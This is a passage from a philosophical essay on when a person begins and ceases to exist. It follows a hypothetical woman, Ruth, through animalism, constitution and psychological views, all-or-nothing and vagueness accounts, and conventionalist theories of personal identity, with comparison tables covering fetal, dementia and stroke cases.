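She replies to the problem of two thinkers that the person and the organism borrow properties from each other. The statue and the lump each weigh a ton, but a scale shows one ton because they share a single weight. The lump has this weight in its own right, and the statue has it "derivatively", by being made of the lump. The lump, in turn, gets its beauty from the statue. Similarly, the organism is a person only derivatively, through the person it constitutes, so there is one person in the chair. When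 the organism thinks "I", it refers to that person. McMahan grants that this may be coherent but still thinks it leaves one conscious being too many in his chair.

### Four cases

The three accounts differ on four cases that come up in law and medicine. The table shows whether Ruth exists in each case under each account.

| | Psychological continuity | Embodied mind | Constitution view |
|---|---|---|---|
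| Fetus at 10 weeks | No | No | No |
| Newborn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent vegetative state | No | No | No |
| Late dementia, still conscious | No, after an unclear period | Yes | Disputed |

Ordinary animalists answer yes to all four. Those who think that we are distinct from our organisms all agree about the early fetus and the vegetative patient, so they disagree only about cases in which there is a mind without self-awareness.

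The entry for late dementia under the constitution view depends on how one reads Baker. *Problems with a Constitution Account of Persons* concludes that we are essentially self-conscious, and that a merely sentient being takes our place in late Alzheimer's disease. Any advance directive that Ruth had signed would then decide the treatment of someone else. But if a newborn's rudimentary perspective is enough to make her a person, it is hard to see why the perspective of an old woman who can still feel, want things and respond to people should not be enough too. One could reply that the baby's perspective, unlike the old woman's, will develop, but that would make Ruth's existence today depend on what she might do later.

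### Two people, one organism

The best real-life argument against animalism concerns conjoined twins. Abigail and Brittany Hensel have two heads and share one body below the neck. Each has her own thoughts and character, feels sensations on her own side and controls the limbs there. Nobody doubts that they are two people. They have two hearts and two stomachs, but only one liver and one urinary system, and their immune system treats every cell of both as its own. McMahan concludes from facts like these that they are two people but only one organism. The twins cannot both be identical to that organism, because then they would be identical to each other, and it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is. So neither twin is an organism. We aren't organisms either, since there's no reason to think that the twins are a different kind of being from everyone else.

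An animalist can answer that two overlapping organisms are present, each controlled by its own brain. McMahan compares this to saying that an aeroplane with controls for a pilot and a copilot is two aeroplanes. He also imagines a stronger case, in which twins have two cerebrums but only one brainstem, and so a single control centre for the body's vital functions. The Hensel twins, however, have two brainstems. I think their case is a serious challenge to animalism, but it doesn't refute the view unless we already know how to count organisms.

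The twins are also awkward for Baker. If one organism constitutes two people, there are two things of the same kind in the same place, which philosophers since Locke have usually thought impossible. *Problems with a Constitution Account of Persons* accepts this result and compares the twins to two roads that share a stretch of tarmac. The paper then describes the reverse arrangement, in which two organisms have separate brainstems but share one cerebrum. Both organisms would seem to think the same thoughts, so animalists would face their own problem of too many thinkers.

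### Why identity may not be what matters

If surgeons put the two halves of Ruth's cerebrum into two heads, she cannot be both of the patients who wake up, and nothing makes her one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that she is neither, so she has ceased to exist. But he wrote that to treat this as ordinary death is "to confuse two with zero". She has lost nothing that she would have had if only one half had survived, and before the operation she could reasonably look forward to both lives.

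If that is right, Ruth's reason to care about a future patient in the special way she cares about herself comes from something other than identity. Parfit thought it came from psychological connectedness and continuity, from any cause. McMahan accepts the argument from division but rejects this explanation. He points out that if Parfit had described a machine that makes two copies of someone and destroys the original, many readers would not have agreed that the original had what matters, and would have gone on thinking that identity was essential. McMahan thinks the concern has to rest on the survival of the brain regions that produce consciousness, and that its strength depends on how closely a mind is tied to its own future.

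Baker thought that separating identity from what we care about was a serious mistake. She objected to Olson's claim that the patient who receives your cerebrum could be responsible for what you did without being you, since it is a basic principle of morality that people are responsible only for their own deeds. The objection also applies to Parfit, who could reply that the principle is reliable only because nobody has ever divided in two.

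Parfit's claim makes it less important to find the date on which a person ceases to exist, because the relations he thinks matter come in degrees. If he is right, someone who knows how her dementia will progress doesn't need to find out which day that will be. She can know everything that will happen to her mind without knowing the day, and it can be rational for her to care less about later stages as the connections weaken.

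McMahan applies the same idea to the beginning of life. He holds that how bad a death is for someone depends on how much good she loses and how strongly she is psychologically connected to the future in which she would have had it. A fetus that dies just after becoming conscious loses almost a whole human life, but it has hardly any psychological connection to that life, so its death is much less bad for it than an older child's death is for the child. Whether Ruth began at 22 weeks or at 28 therefore makes only a modest difference to what she would have lost by dying at 28 weeks.

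The start of consciousness still makes some difference, because McMahan thinks that an abortion before consciousness is possible has no victim. He gives more importance to becoming a person, because he thinks killing a person is wrong in that it violates the respect she is owed, however much or little she would lose. He suggests that this respect may depend on a capacity for autonomy, which children acquire gradually, perhaps between the ages of two and six. Children in this period may, he suggests, have an intermediate moral status, though most people think that killing a four-year-old is at least as wrong as killing an adult. He admits that he has not worked out what protection this status would give them.

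## The view that there is always a yes-or-no answer

Almost every view described so far allows Ruth to begin or end gradually. Many people find this hard to believe. A house can be half built, because the bricks and beams exist whether or not they amount to a house yet. It is much harder to say what it would mean for *someone* to half exist. However faint an experience is, it seems that either somebody is having it or nobody is.

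### Identity as a further fact

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, called this all-or-nothing conception of persons the Simple View. On this view, it is a further fact that an old woman and a schoolgirl are the same person, beyond all the facts about how their bodies and minds are connected, and this further fact holds either completely or not at all. Parfit defended the opposing Complex View, on which personal identity consists in those connections, and he offered a rough test of which view someone holds. After the Norman Conquest it may be unclear whether the same nation still existed, but once we know what happened to the people and the political system, there is nothing left to find out. Someone who thinks there would be something left to find out about Ruth, even after learning everything about her body and mind, is assuming the Simple View.

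The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid drew a similar contrast in the eighteenth century. He thought that when we ask whether a ship or a tree is still the same one, we are often asking about words. But he held that a person's identity "admits not of degrees, or of more and less", in a passage that Parfit (1984) quotes in *Reasons and Persons*.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived this position in the twentieth century. As Donahue explains in *The Person as a Brain Microparticle*, Chisholm held that the question whether someone is the same person as before always has a correct answer, and that convention never decides it. One of his arguments, in *Is There A Mind-Body Problem?* (1978), starts from the fact that a body consists of different matter on different days, so we could say that a series of different things stands in for it. But when Ruth is sad, nothing else feels sad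 on her behalf, so she is not a series of stand-ins. Chisholm was willing to consider that a person might be a tiny particle in the brain that never gains or loses a part. Donahue replies to the argument about Ruth that a stage in her life does not feel sad on her behalf, because for Ruth to be sad at a given time is just for her stage at that time to be sad.

In *On the Simplicity of the Soul* (1991), Chisholm argued that we may be simple substances, or things without parts. He reasoned that you cannot row a boat unless there is a boat, but you can think about rowing even if nothing exists except you, and nothing in the logic of thinking requires you to have parts. He accepted that we need brains to think, just as we need eyes to see, but denied that the brain does our thinking for us.

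This would explain why existence is all or nothing for people, since something without parts cannot come together piece by piece as a chair can. But the argument shows at most that a thinker *could* be simple, and Chisholm claimed only that the doctrine was a live option. Nor does the argument establish when a person begins or ends. Chisholm thought that a person could lose even the power to think and later regain it, so the absence of a mind in the early embryo, or in the patient after the stroke, would not prove that Ruth was absent.

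### Souls and the moment they arrive

Richard Swinburne uses the claim that identity is all-or-nothing to argue that souls exist. As Schwenkler summarises the argument in *No Work for a Theory of Personal Identity*, there is always a fact about whether a person at one time is the same as a person at another, but theories that appeal to the body, the mind or both cannot settle some real and imaginary cases. The argument concludes that those theories are false and that dualism gains support because it can settle such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Swinburne's version of dualism holds that each of us is a compound of an immaterial soul and an organism.

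Parfit denies the first premise, so the argument will not persuade anyone who agrees with him. The verdicts would not help a doctor either, since nobody can observe when a soul arrives.

Someone who believes in souls can still deny that we begin at fertilization. Thomas Aquinas, following Aristotle, held that the embryo first has a vegetative soul, responsible for growth, and then a sensitive soul, responsible for feeling. He thought God creates the rational soul only when the body is organized enough to receive it. In an early work he repeated Aristotle's figures of about forty days for a male embryo and ninety for a female.

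Aquinas rejected the suggestion that a single soul develops through these stages. He thought that the form that makes a thing what it is cannot come in degrees, so each new soul has to replace the previous one. On his view, Ruth would have begun at a single instant some weeks into the pregnancy, and the embryo whose slow growth prepared for her was something else. Her end is less clear. Aquinas believed that the rational soul survives death, but he also wrote that "my soul is not I", and his interpreters still disagree about whether the person exists between death and resurrection.

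### Half-expecting a pain

Suppose Ruth's doctor tells her, soon after the diagnosis, that in five years the patient in her bed will be in severe pain, and that it will be neither true nor false that this patient is Ruth. Bernard Williams asked in *The Self and the Future* what anyone could do with such information.

If Ruth knew only that one of five people was going to be hurt, she would feel a mixture of fear and hope, because it would turn out either to be her or not. If she expected something terrible to happen to her but had no idea what, she would simply be afraid. The doctor's news fits neither pattern, because no further fact will emerge about whether the patient is her. Williams wrote that fear in such a case seems "neither appropriate, nor inappropriate, nor appropriately equivocal". If Ruth imagines the pain from the inside, she assumes that the patient will be her, and if she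 refuses to imagine it that way, she assumes the opposite. She might try to feel the ambivalent concern that people have for a treasured object that has changed almost beyond recognition, but that would mean thinking of the patient as something other than herself.

Williams thought it would be even worse to tell Ruth that the matter was settled by convention. Lawyers have to decide who owns a piece of property after a bewildering transformation, and they can do so on any reasonable grounds. But it is hard to see how a decision to call somebody else "Ruth" could give her a reason to stop being afraid. Williams tentatively suggested that we should fear what will happen to our bodies, whatever happens to our minds. He did not conclude that we have souls.

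Donahue sets out a related argument suggested by Geoffrey Madell's work. When I see a friend's face and hear his voice, both experiences belong to one subject, and it makes no sense to say that this state of consciousness is partly mine. On this view, the future pain must therefore be wholly Ruth's or not hers at all. This doesn't follow, because the pain can belong wholly to the patient even if it is unsettled whether the patient is Ruth.

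Williams's argument is better, because it shows that we have no attitude suited to a borderline case of our own survival. But we rarely have to think about such cases, so it would not be surprising if no ordinary emotion fitted them. Ruth can also know exactly how the patient's body and mind will be related to hers, and Parfit would advise her to base her concern on that. The argument has less force at the beginning of life, since an embryo cannot wonder whether it will become somebody.

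### Twenty-three million seconds

Pregnancy lasts about 266 days from fertilization, which is 22,982,400 seconds. Suppose that Ruth did not exist in the first of these seconds. The following argument then seems to show that she never began:

1. Ruth did not exist in the first second of the pregnancy.
2. For any second, if she did not exist then, she did not exist one second later.
3. So she did not exist at birth.

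The second premise is attractive because so little happens in a second. A few cells take in a little more material, and perhaps one of them divides. No change of that size seems enough to bring someone into being. But applying the premise about 23 million times leads to a conclusion that almost everyone rejects.

If she began at fertilization, the series is shorter, but fertilization still takes a day, and none of that day's 86,400 seconds stands out as the moment she began. If she began when she became self-aware, the series is longer.

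Anyone who thinks there is always a yes-or-no answer must say that the second premise is false and that Ruth began in one particular second. Someone who believes in souls can explain what was special about that second, but a doctor with perfect instruments might not have noticed anything. Parfit observed that people who want a sharp beginning tend to settle on conception, because birth is an implausible starting point and no line drawn during pregnancy seems more plausible.

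Parfit preferred to deny that at every moment Ruth either exists or does not. He wrote that a fertilized egg slowly becomes a human being and a person, just as an acorn slowly becomes an oak. He inferred that an early abortion is not wrong, and that abortion gradually becomes seriously wrong as the pregnancy goes on. The comparison does not quite support his denial, because the acorn and the oak are arguably one plant that existed all along. In that case, *being an oak* comes in degrees but the plant's existence does not.

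### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit's main argument uses an imaginary series of operations that change both his body and his mind. In the first case, surgeons do nothing to him. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with cells modelled on those of the actress Greta Garbo at thirty, so he wakes up with some apparent memories of her life and a new enjoyment of acting. In each later case, they replace slightly more. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build a perfect replica of Garbo out of new matter.

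Parfit allows three responses to series of this general kind:

- The person who wakes up is Parfit in every case.
- There is a sharp line somewhere, and Parfit survives only on one side of it.
- In some of the middle cases, the question whether the person is Parfit has no answer.

He thought the first response was least implausible for a different series, in which the surgeons replace cells with exact duplicates and the patient's mind stays the same. That response is hopeless here, because the replica of Garbo in the last case has no connection with Parfit.

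The remaining options are that there is a sharp line between the cases or that some cases have no answer. If there is a sharp line, a few cells can make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever discover which ones. Performing the operations would not help, because a patient who believes that he is Parfit may be wrong. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases the question of whether the patient is Parfit is empty. We would already know everything about what happens, and "he is Parfit" and "he is someone else" would be two descriptions of the same outcome.

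Parfit accepted that souls could have provided a sharp line. If memory and character depended on a soul, replacing a patient's brain cells might change nothing until some critical point, when the patient's whole psychology would vanish at once. He argued that the evidence is against this, because our mental lives depend on our brains and the connections between an earlier and a later mind can weaken to any degree. A dualist could answer that a soul does not carry memory or character, so it might leave without any psychological sign. There would then still be a sharp line, but we would have no hope of finding it.

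Parfit also thought that people who reject souls cannot defend the sharp line, since nothing would make one case different from the next. Xie (2023) disagrees in *Brutal Personal Identity*. He holds that being a person is a fundamental fact that nothing else explains, and that it requires no soul. So someone could have all of Ruth's memories, and a body continuous with hers, without being Ruth. Critics object that we could then never know that we survive from one day to the next. Xie replies that physical and psychological continuity are good evidence of survival, although they do not guarantee it. This reply is reasonable for ordinary life, but in the middle of Parfit's spectrum that evidence is too mixed to support either answer.

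One could also draw an arbitrary line just to have an answer. Parfit did not object to this, but he pointed out that such a line could not make it rational to consider one case as good as ordinary survival and the case next to it as bad as death.

### Three accounts of vagueness

Ordinary words such as "bald" produce the same puzzle. Removing a single hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing all of them one at a time does. Philosophers have three main explanations, and each gives a different account of when Ruth began.

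Timothy Williamson defends the epistemic view, on which an exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, although we cannot know that number. Someone who guessed it correctly would be right only by luck, and so would not know it, because they would have been just as confident if the line had been one hair further along. If Williamson is right, Parfit's complaint that nobody could find the line does not show that there isn't one. Ruth could have begun in a definite second even if she has no soul. But the line would not be a deep fact about her, because it depends partly on how people use words. If speakers had used "Ruth" or "exist" slightly differently, the sentence "Ruth has begun to exist" might have become true a second earlier.

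Kit Fine developed a second account, called supervaluationism. A precisification is a permissible way of making a vague word exact. On Fine's account, a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

Suppose we agree that Ruth began when the embryo formed a body axis. Suppose also, for simplicity, that "has begun to exist" can be made precise in only three ways, which date her beginning to day 14, day 15 and day 16. The table shows the consequences.

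| Sentence | Day 14 | Day 15 | Day 16 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth had begun to exist by day 10 | False | False | False | False |
| Ruth had begun to exist by day 20 | True | True | True | True |
| Ruth had begun to exist by day 15 | True | True | False | Neither |
| Ruth began to exist on day 15 | False | True | False | Neither |
| By day 15, Ruth either had or had not begun to exist | True | True | True | True |
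| There was a day on which Ruth began to exist | True | True | True | True |

The fifth sentence, "Either someone is there or no one is," matters most for the all-or-nothing view. It is true on day 15 even though neither half of it is true, so it is compatible with borderline cases, although it sounds like a rejection of them. Someone can therefore accept the sentence and still think that the question has no answer.

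Supervaluationism also explains why the argument about seconds is so tempting. The argument's second premise is false, because every precisification puts Ruth's beginning at some second. But different precisifications put it at different seconds, so we can never point to one and say that the premise fails there. Critics find it hard to accept that the last sentence in the table is true even though it is not true of any particular day that Ruth began on it.

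The remaining account is that the vagueness is in the world. Its defenders can accept the same table, but they think the answer on day 15 would stay open no matter how precisely we spoke, because the embryo's condition does not settle it. Williamson would say instead that one of the three columns is correct and we cannot know which.

### Evans's argument

In a one-page paper of 1978, Gareth Evans argued that identity could not be vague in the world. Suppose that we give the name "Dot" to something in the womb on day 15, and that it is indeterminate whether Dot is Ruth. Evans's reasoning then runs as follows:

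1. It is indeterminate whether Dot is Ruth.
2. So Ruth has the property of being indeterminately identical to Dot.
3. It is not indeterminate whether Dot is Dot.
4. So Dot does not have the property of being indeterminately identical to Dot.
5. If Dot were Ruth, they would have all the same properties.
6. So Dot is not Ruth.

We supposed that the question had no answer, and we have apparently proved that the answer is no. Evans derived a contradiction from this by adding an assumption about the logic of "indeterminate".

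The standard reply, which David Lewis made well known, is that the step from line 1 to line 2 fails if a name is imprecise. Perhaps there are two things in the womb, only one of which is Ruth, and we never settled which we were calling "Dot". Then "Dot is Ruth" is true on one way of making the name precise and false on the other, so line 1 is correct. But neither thing is indeterminately identical to anything. One is definitely Ruth, the other definitely is not, and only the reference of our name is left open.

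Parfit also believed that the argument had been answered. Lewis's reply does not help someone who thinks that both names are precise and that the indeterminacy is in the world itself. That person has to reject a different part of the argument, for instance by denying that "being indeterminately identical to Dot" is a genuine property.

### Borderline existence and borderline baldness

A man who is borderline bald certainly exists. We can count his hairs, and the only doubt is whether the word "bald" applies to him. But if it is borderline whether Ruth exists, there may be nobody to be the borderline case. Galton (2006), in *On the Process of Coming into Existence*, raises the related puzzle of how we can refer to something that is still coming into existence, since it does not exist yet.

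Sider developed an argument that existence cannot be vague. Imagine a universe that contains two particles, and suppose it is vague whether they make up a third thing. It must then be vague whether there are at least three things, which we can write as:

∃x ∃y ∃z (x ≠ y and y ≠ z and x ≠ z)

This means that there is an x, a y and a z, all different from one another. It contains only logical words such as "there is", "and", "not" and "identical". Sider thinks a vague word must have several precisifications, and that these words do not. Suppose "there is" had two, one that included the third thing and one that excluded it. If there is something for the second to exclude, then the third thing exists, so it cannot be vague whether it does.

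Elizabeth Barnes replies that the argument assumes vagueness always comes from our words. If the world itself can be unsettled, "there is" can have a single exact meaning even when there is no answer to whether there are three things. Her reply answers the argument, but only by accepting the most disputed of the three accounts of vagueness. Van Inwagen needs some reply of this kind, because on his view an organism begins when its life does, and a life may not begin at an exact moment.

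Sider avoids vague existence in another way. He believes in many overlapping things, each with an exact beginning. One begins on day 14, another on day 15 and another on day 16, and afterwards they share all their matter. The only vagueness is in which of them the name "Ruth" refers to, so her beginning is no more mysterious than the onset of baldness. Borderline existence is therefore harder to accept than borderline baldness only for someone who thinks that just one thing in the womb could be Ruth. The drawback of Sider's view is that it puts many things where we thought there was one, which raises the problem of too many thinkers.

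Neither position implies that Ruth's existence depends on convention. Nobody can say exactly when night falls, but it is dark at midnight whatever our conventions are. Even a sharp boundary can be entirely conventional. In England, people become adults at the start of their eighteenth birthdays because Parliament chose that moment. Someone who thinks our practices help bring Ruth into existence, or keep her there, needs a better reason than the lack of an exact second at which she began.

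## The view that convention settles the matter

Conventionalists think they have a better reason in disputes that continue after everyone has agreed about the facts. Suppose that two doctors at Ruth's bedside after the stroke agree about every scan and about what her body will do next, but one says that Ruth is still there and the other says that she has gone. If Parfit's remark about "Will that person be me?" applies here too, the doctors disagree only about how to use a word, and no further test could show which of them is right.

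*Relativism and Persistence* (Olson 1997) describes several philosophers who went further than Parfit. J. L. Mackie suggested that we could extend personal identity, by reforming our concepts, to cases in which someone copies the information in one brain onto another. Peter Unger imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his brain, and held that our conventions determine the point at which he no longer definitely survives. Robert Nozick thought that people's identity over time depends partly on how they conceive of themselves, so its conditions could vary from one person to the next.

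Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, in *Conativism about Personal Identity*, develop the idea with a story about a teletransporter, which destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact copy somewhere else. Martha expects to survive the trip and Phyllida expects to die. They agree about what the machine does and what "survive" means in English, and they agree that no souls are involved, but their dispute continues. The remaining difference is in what they care about. Martha anticipates the copy's experiences as her own, and Phyllida does not. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller conclude that each woman is right about herself, and that her attitudes help make her right.

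Chisholm would have replied that there is a further fact, which one of the women has got wrong. Even someone who rejects further facts could say that nothing settles the matter, so conventionalists need to explain why attitudes should settle it. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller answer that survival has to be something we care about. If Ruth could learn from a theory which future patient was her and still wonder why that should concern her, they would doubt that it was a theory of personal identity. Parfit would not accept this, because he thought that identity and what matters do not always coincide.

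### Conventions that nobody notices

We don't consult a convention to find out whether we will still exist tomorrow. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, argue that this is because the convention is so well settled. In ordinary life a person's body and mind continue together. Everyone cares in a special way about a future being who will have both, and nobody cares in that way about one who will have neither. Because the answer is always the same, convention seems to play no part in it.

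We notice the convention only when the body or the mind continues without the other, as happens in stories about teletransportation and, less neatly, in real cases of dementia and amnesia. A habit of caring about beings who have both kinds of continuity doesn't settle how to treat a being who has only one. People can extend the habit in different ways, and each extension seems to imply that a different candidate is the person. Some of these habits may be innate. If so, they are probably crude, because they evolved for situations our ancestors met, which didn't include patients whose hearts were still beating after their brains had died.

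This explains why we are certain about most cases and don't know what to say about a few, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Snowdon's caution about cerebrum transplants suggests that people could be confident about familiar cases and unsure about strange ones even if convention played no part in either.

### Four versions

Kristie Miller distinguishes four kinds of conventionalism in *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism*. The mildest, which is about language, holds that several things are located where Ruth is, each with its own beginning and end, and that our use of the word "person" determines which of them we are talking about. Had we used the word differently, we would have been talking about something else, but nothing would have lasted any longer or shorter. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find this too weak to be interesting, since it is also a convention that "gold"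 refers to a metal.

On the next version there are still several candidates, but the person is the one around which we organize our person-directed practices. If the people in a village talk about persons in a confused way but always make plans for, blame and compensate organisms, then the persons in that village are organisms, however the villagers define "person".

Strong conventionalism, which Miller developed with David Braddon-Mitchell, makes the practices *part* of the person. They compare persons to nations. A stretch of land is not a nation unless people treat it as one, by guarding its borders, obeying its laws and thinking of themselves as its citizens. In 1989 the practices that helped make up East Germany collapsed fairly quickly, while the land and the people stayed where they were. Similarly, a human being might be conscious but have no sense of a past and never look forward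 to anything, and others might not hold her responsible or regard her as owning anything. On this view, she would not be a person.

A nation's practices also determine which later nation counts as the same one, and Miller thinks our practices do the same for persons. If Ruth's anticipation and planning extend only to people whose minds are continuous with hers, then only those people can be later stages of Ruth. Different persons would have existed if our practices had been different, so this version doesn't require many existing candidates for our practices to choose among.

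Miller has also defended a fourth version, eliminative conventionalism, on which "person", like "puppy", describes something during a phase of its existence. A person is nothing over and above whatever is going through its person phase, just as a puppy is nothing over and above the dog. Statements about persons can still be true. "The bride and the grandmother are the same person" is true if something was in its person phase at the wedding, something was in its person phase later, the two phases are psychologically continuous, and the right practices connect them. The two phases need not belong to the same object, so a traveller and her copy could be the same person although they are different animals.

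Many animalists also say that "person" names a phase, but they use the organism to explain when Ruth begins and ends. On Miller's view, the organism's history settles only the organism's own beginning and end, and whether the bride and the grandmother are the same person depends partly on how people treat them and how they think of themselves.

### Whose attitudes count

In *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* (2024), Kovacs classifies these theories by asking four things about each:

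- Is it weak or strong? Convention may merely pick out the person, or it may help to make her persist.
- Is it private or public? Ruth's own attitudes may count, or those of her community.
- Is it based on beliefs? If not, it may rely on desires, feelings or social practices.
- Is it relative to the one who persists or to the one who judges? Ruth's survival may depend on attitudes on her side of the question, or its truth may vary with the attitudes of whoever is assessing it.

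Kovacs's own theory is weak, private and based on beliefs. Suppose a scientist removes your cerebrum. Kovacs thinks two things, Thinker and Breather, shared your place before the operation. Thinker goes where the cerebrum goes, and Breather stays behind as a living body without a mind. Each would have had the same history whatever you believed. You are whichever one better fits your beliefs about yourself, such as "I was once a fetus" and "I wouldn't survive total amnesia".

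Kovacs compares "I" to "now". If it rains on and off all day, you can truly say "It's raining now" during a dry couple of seconds, because by "now" you mean the whole day. What you have in mind helps determine how long a period "now" covers, and he thinks the same is true of "I".

People can still be wrong about themselves on this theory. Someone whose paranoid ideas about his memories lead him to believe that he is only twenty is mistaken, since he has misread his evidence. A guilty man who persuades himself that he never committed the crime is usually wrong too, because he still hides from the police and wants to make amends, and most of his beliefs make sense only if he is the criminal. But suppose someone accepts all the ordinary evidence about a toddler who lived forty years ago, and simply thinks that twenty years later he replaced the adult the toddler had become. Kovacs has to say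 that this person is right, and admits that this is puzzling.

More cautiously, *Conventionalism about Persons and Reflexive Reference* proposes that attitudes help settle "Will I survive?" in some contexts, but that in others "I" refers to the thinker, whose persistence doesn't depend on anyone's mind.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also prefer a private theory, but they base it on feelings and desires, such as anticipating certain future experiences and wanting to have come from a certain past. They conclude that being the same person comes in degrees, since Ruth can care more about some future patients than others. If she feels only half-connected to the patient she will be in late dementia, that patient may be only partly her. Bernard Williams found a similar idea impossible to make sense of, although here the partial identity follows from the attitude.

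Public theories can include people who have no attitudes yet, such as newborns, more easily than private theories can. Marya Schechtman's theory holds that persons are the things around which we organize our practical and ethical judgments, and it counts both infants and patients in a permanent vegetative state as persons. *Are there dead persons?* argues that the theory should also count the dead, because we still treat them as having moral claims on us, and presents this as a point in the theory's favour. Schechtman rejects the label "conventionalist" because she holds that what a person's continuation requires isn't up to us. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller still call her a conventionalist, because on her theory those requirements would be different if our practices were different.

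The newest work extends the idea to what makes someone a person at all. Muñoz-Corcuera argues that being a person means occupying a role within certain normative conventions, rather than having advanced mental capacities. This alone doesn't settle when Ruth began. An animalist could agree that she became a person when her family gave her that role, but hold that she existed before then.

### One life under four conventions

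The weaker versions of conventionalism require four things to share Ruth's place for much of her life. The dates when each begins and ends come from views about organisms and minds that philosophers already defend.

| Candidate | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| The organism | Early in pregnancy | When its biological life ends |
| The body | Early in pregnancy | When the corpse has fallen apart |
| The embodied mind | Between about 20 and 28 weeks | At the stroke |
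| The self-aware person | At about two years old | In late dementia, before the stroke |

Everyone can accept this table. A convention adds the name "Ruth". "Ruth had begun at ten weeks" is true if people's words and practices attach to the organism, and false if they attach to the embodied mind. The second table shows which answers each convention makes true.

| Convention: Ruth is… | Had she begun at ten weeks? | Had she begun at birth? | Has she died by late dementia? | Has she died after the stroke? | Is she in the casket at her funeral? |
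|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the organism | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| the body | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| the embodied mind | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| the self-aware person | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No two rows are the same, although the medical history is the same in all of them. The last column is there because dying and ceasing to exist can be different events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes dying as, roughly, losing one's life. If Ruth is the body, she loses her life when the organism does, then continues to exist for some time as a dead body. A mind has no metabolism, so in the bottom two rows "died" can only mean that she no longer exists.

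On the strong version, the rows of the first table would describe the different careers a person could have, depending on which practices helped to make her up. They would no longer list four things that were there all along, any of which might have been Ruth. On the eliminative version, "Had she begun?" becomes two questions, one about the organism and one about its person phase, because the organism may exist for years before that phase starts.

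### What conventionalism is not

Sider thinks that nothing settles which candidate we mean, so he could accept the first table but refuse to choose a row in the second. On his view, "Ruth has died" is indeterminate after the stroke, neither true nor false. A conventionalist can say instead that our practices favour one row, which makes the answer definite.

Olson explains why vagueness alone would not give conventionalists what they want, which is for each community to be entirely right, and right *because* of its conventions. If Mary is borderline tall, someone who calls her tall and someone who denies it are each half right and half wrong. Anyone can describe her either way, whatever community they come from.

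Miller doubts that our practices leave many cases open. She suspects that even for teletransportation, which they may not seem to cover, the answer would become clear the first time somebody used the machine. The traveller who stepped out would either feel responsible for what the earlier one had done or not, and other people would treat her as the same person or as a newcomer. So there may already be an answer, fixed by dispositions that nobody can identify in advance. By this reasoning, the status of the first patients whose hearts kept beating after their brains had died would have depended on how families and doctors were already disposed to treat them, even if nobody had yet thought about the question.

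A different problem arises if our practices conflict. After the stroke, Ruth's daughter might sit with her, hold her hand and pay the bills from an account in Ruth's name, but also grieve for her and stop consulting her wishes about anything new. Such conflicts can therefore arise in ordinary life as well as in science fiction. Conventionalists usually propose giving more weight to the more important practices, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this. Miller thinks that if even the core practices turned out to track quite different things, we should conclude that there are no persons, rather than that it is indeterminate when they end.

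Pluralists hold a different view, that there is more than one correct account of what we are or of what our survival consists in. Cleeveley (2024), for example, thinks the claims that I am an animal and that I am a person in Locke's sense are compatible, and that there are good reasons to make both. A pluralist of this sort can say that Ruth survived the stroke in one sense but not in another. That could be true whatever anyone's practices were, so it does not make her survival conventional.

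### How two communities can both be right

Imagine two communities whose doctors know the same neurology. In the first, people hold a funeral when someone permanently loses consciousness. The heirs take the house, the widower may remarry, and healthy people feel no personal dread about what might happen to their bodies afterwards. In the second, a permanently unconscious patient still owns her house and is still married, and healthy people worry about how nurses would treat *them* in that condition. The first community says that its members die when they suffer a stroke like Ruth's, while the second says that they survive.

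This looks like a contradiction. Olson insists that anyone who says both are right must restate the two claims so that they no longer conflict. If I tell you that a novel is good and isn't good, I can explain that the plot is clever and the dialogue is wooden. It would not help to point out that in the Tlingit language the sounds of "Jane did not perish" might mean that the sun is shining, because then one of the speakers would no longer be talking about Jane.

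The claims mean different things under different versions of conventionalism. If there are several candidates, the first community uses "person" for minds and the second uses it for organisms, and both kinds of thing exist in both places. The drawback is that there are then more things in every hospital bed than we thought. If persons are partly made of practices, the two communities contain different kinds of persons, which cease to exist under different conditions. If there are strictly no persons, talk about them may be like talk about armies. Olson suggests that there may be no such object as an army, only soldiers and equipment. When every soldier has been replaced, we can then call it the same army or a new one, provided we agree on what we mean.

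On the first two accounts the communities don't really disagree, because they are describing different things. Miller accepts this in *Assessor Relative Conativism* and speaks of "faultless differences" instead of faultless disagreements. To explain how both communities can still be talking about survival, she compares survival to pain. Many philosophers think that pain is whatever state plays a certain part in a creature's life, and that different physical states could play that part in different creatures. In the same way, a person's survival is whatever relation people organize their anticipation, guilt and regret around, and that relation could differ from one community to another.

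If a visitor from the second community says that a patient from the first hasn't died, and the patient's neighbours say that she has, they really disagree. On a theory relative to the one who persists, the attitudes of the patient or her community settle whether she has died, so the visitor is mistaken. Miller thinks that we should also take account of how people care about one another, and prefers a theory relative to the one who judges. On that theory, "She has died" is true as the neighbours assess it and false as the visitor assesses it, and neither is mistaken.

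Critics see this as the weak point of the approach. *Conventionalism about Personal Identity* (Munoz-Corcuera and Wagner 2026) includes both defenders and opponents of the view, and Olson's chapter is called "There is no such thing as conventionalism about personal identity". In a talk with the same title, Olson (2024) argued that some versions are intelligible but not really conventionalist, some are conventionalist but unintelligible, and the rest are not very interesting. The mildest of Miller's versions does seem not to be really conventionalist, since it leaves every beginning and end unchanged. Strong conventionalism plainly is conventionalist, so Olson has to show that it is unintelligible or uninteresting.

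Palma Brito (2026), in a review of *Conventionalism about personal identity*, thinks that a conventionalist who wants to avoid relativism must say either that some set of conventions is preferable in each situation or that all communities in fact end up with the same attitudes and practices. The first claim needs a standard for judging conventions that is not itself a convention, and the second depends on evidence about how people think.

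### Why nobody can simply decide to survive

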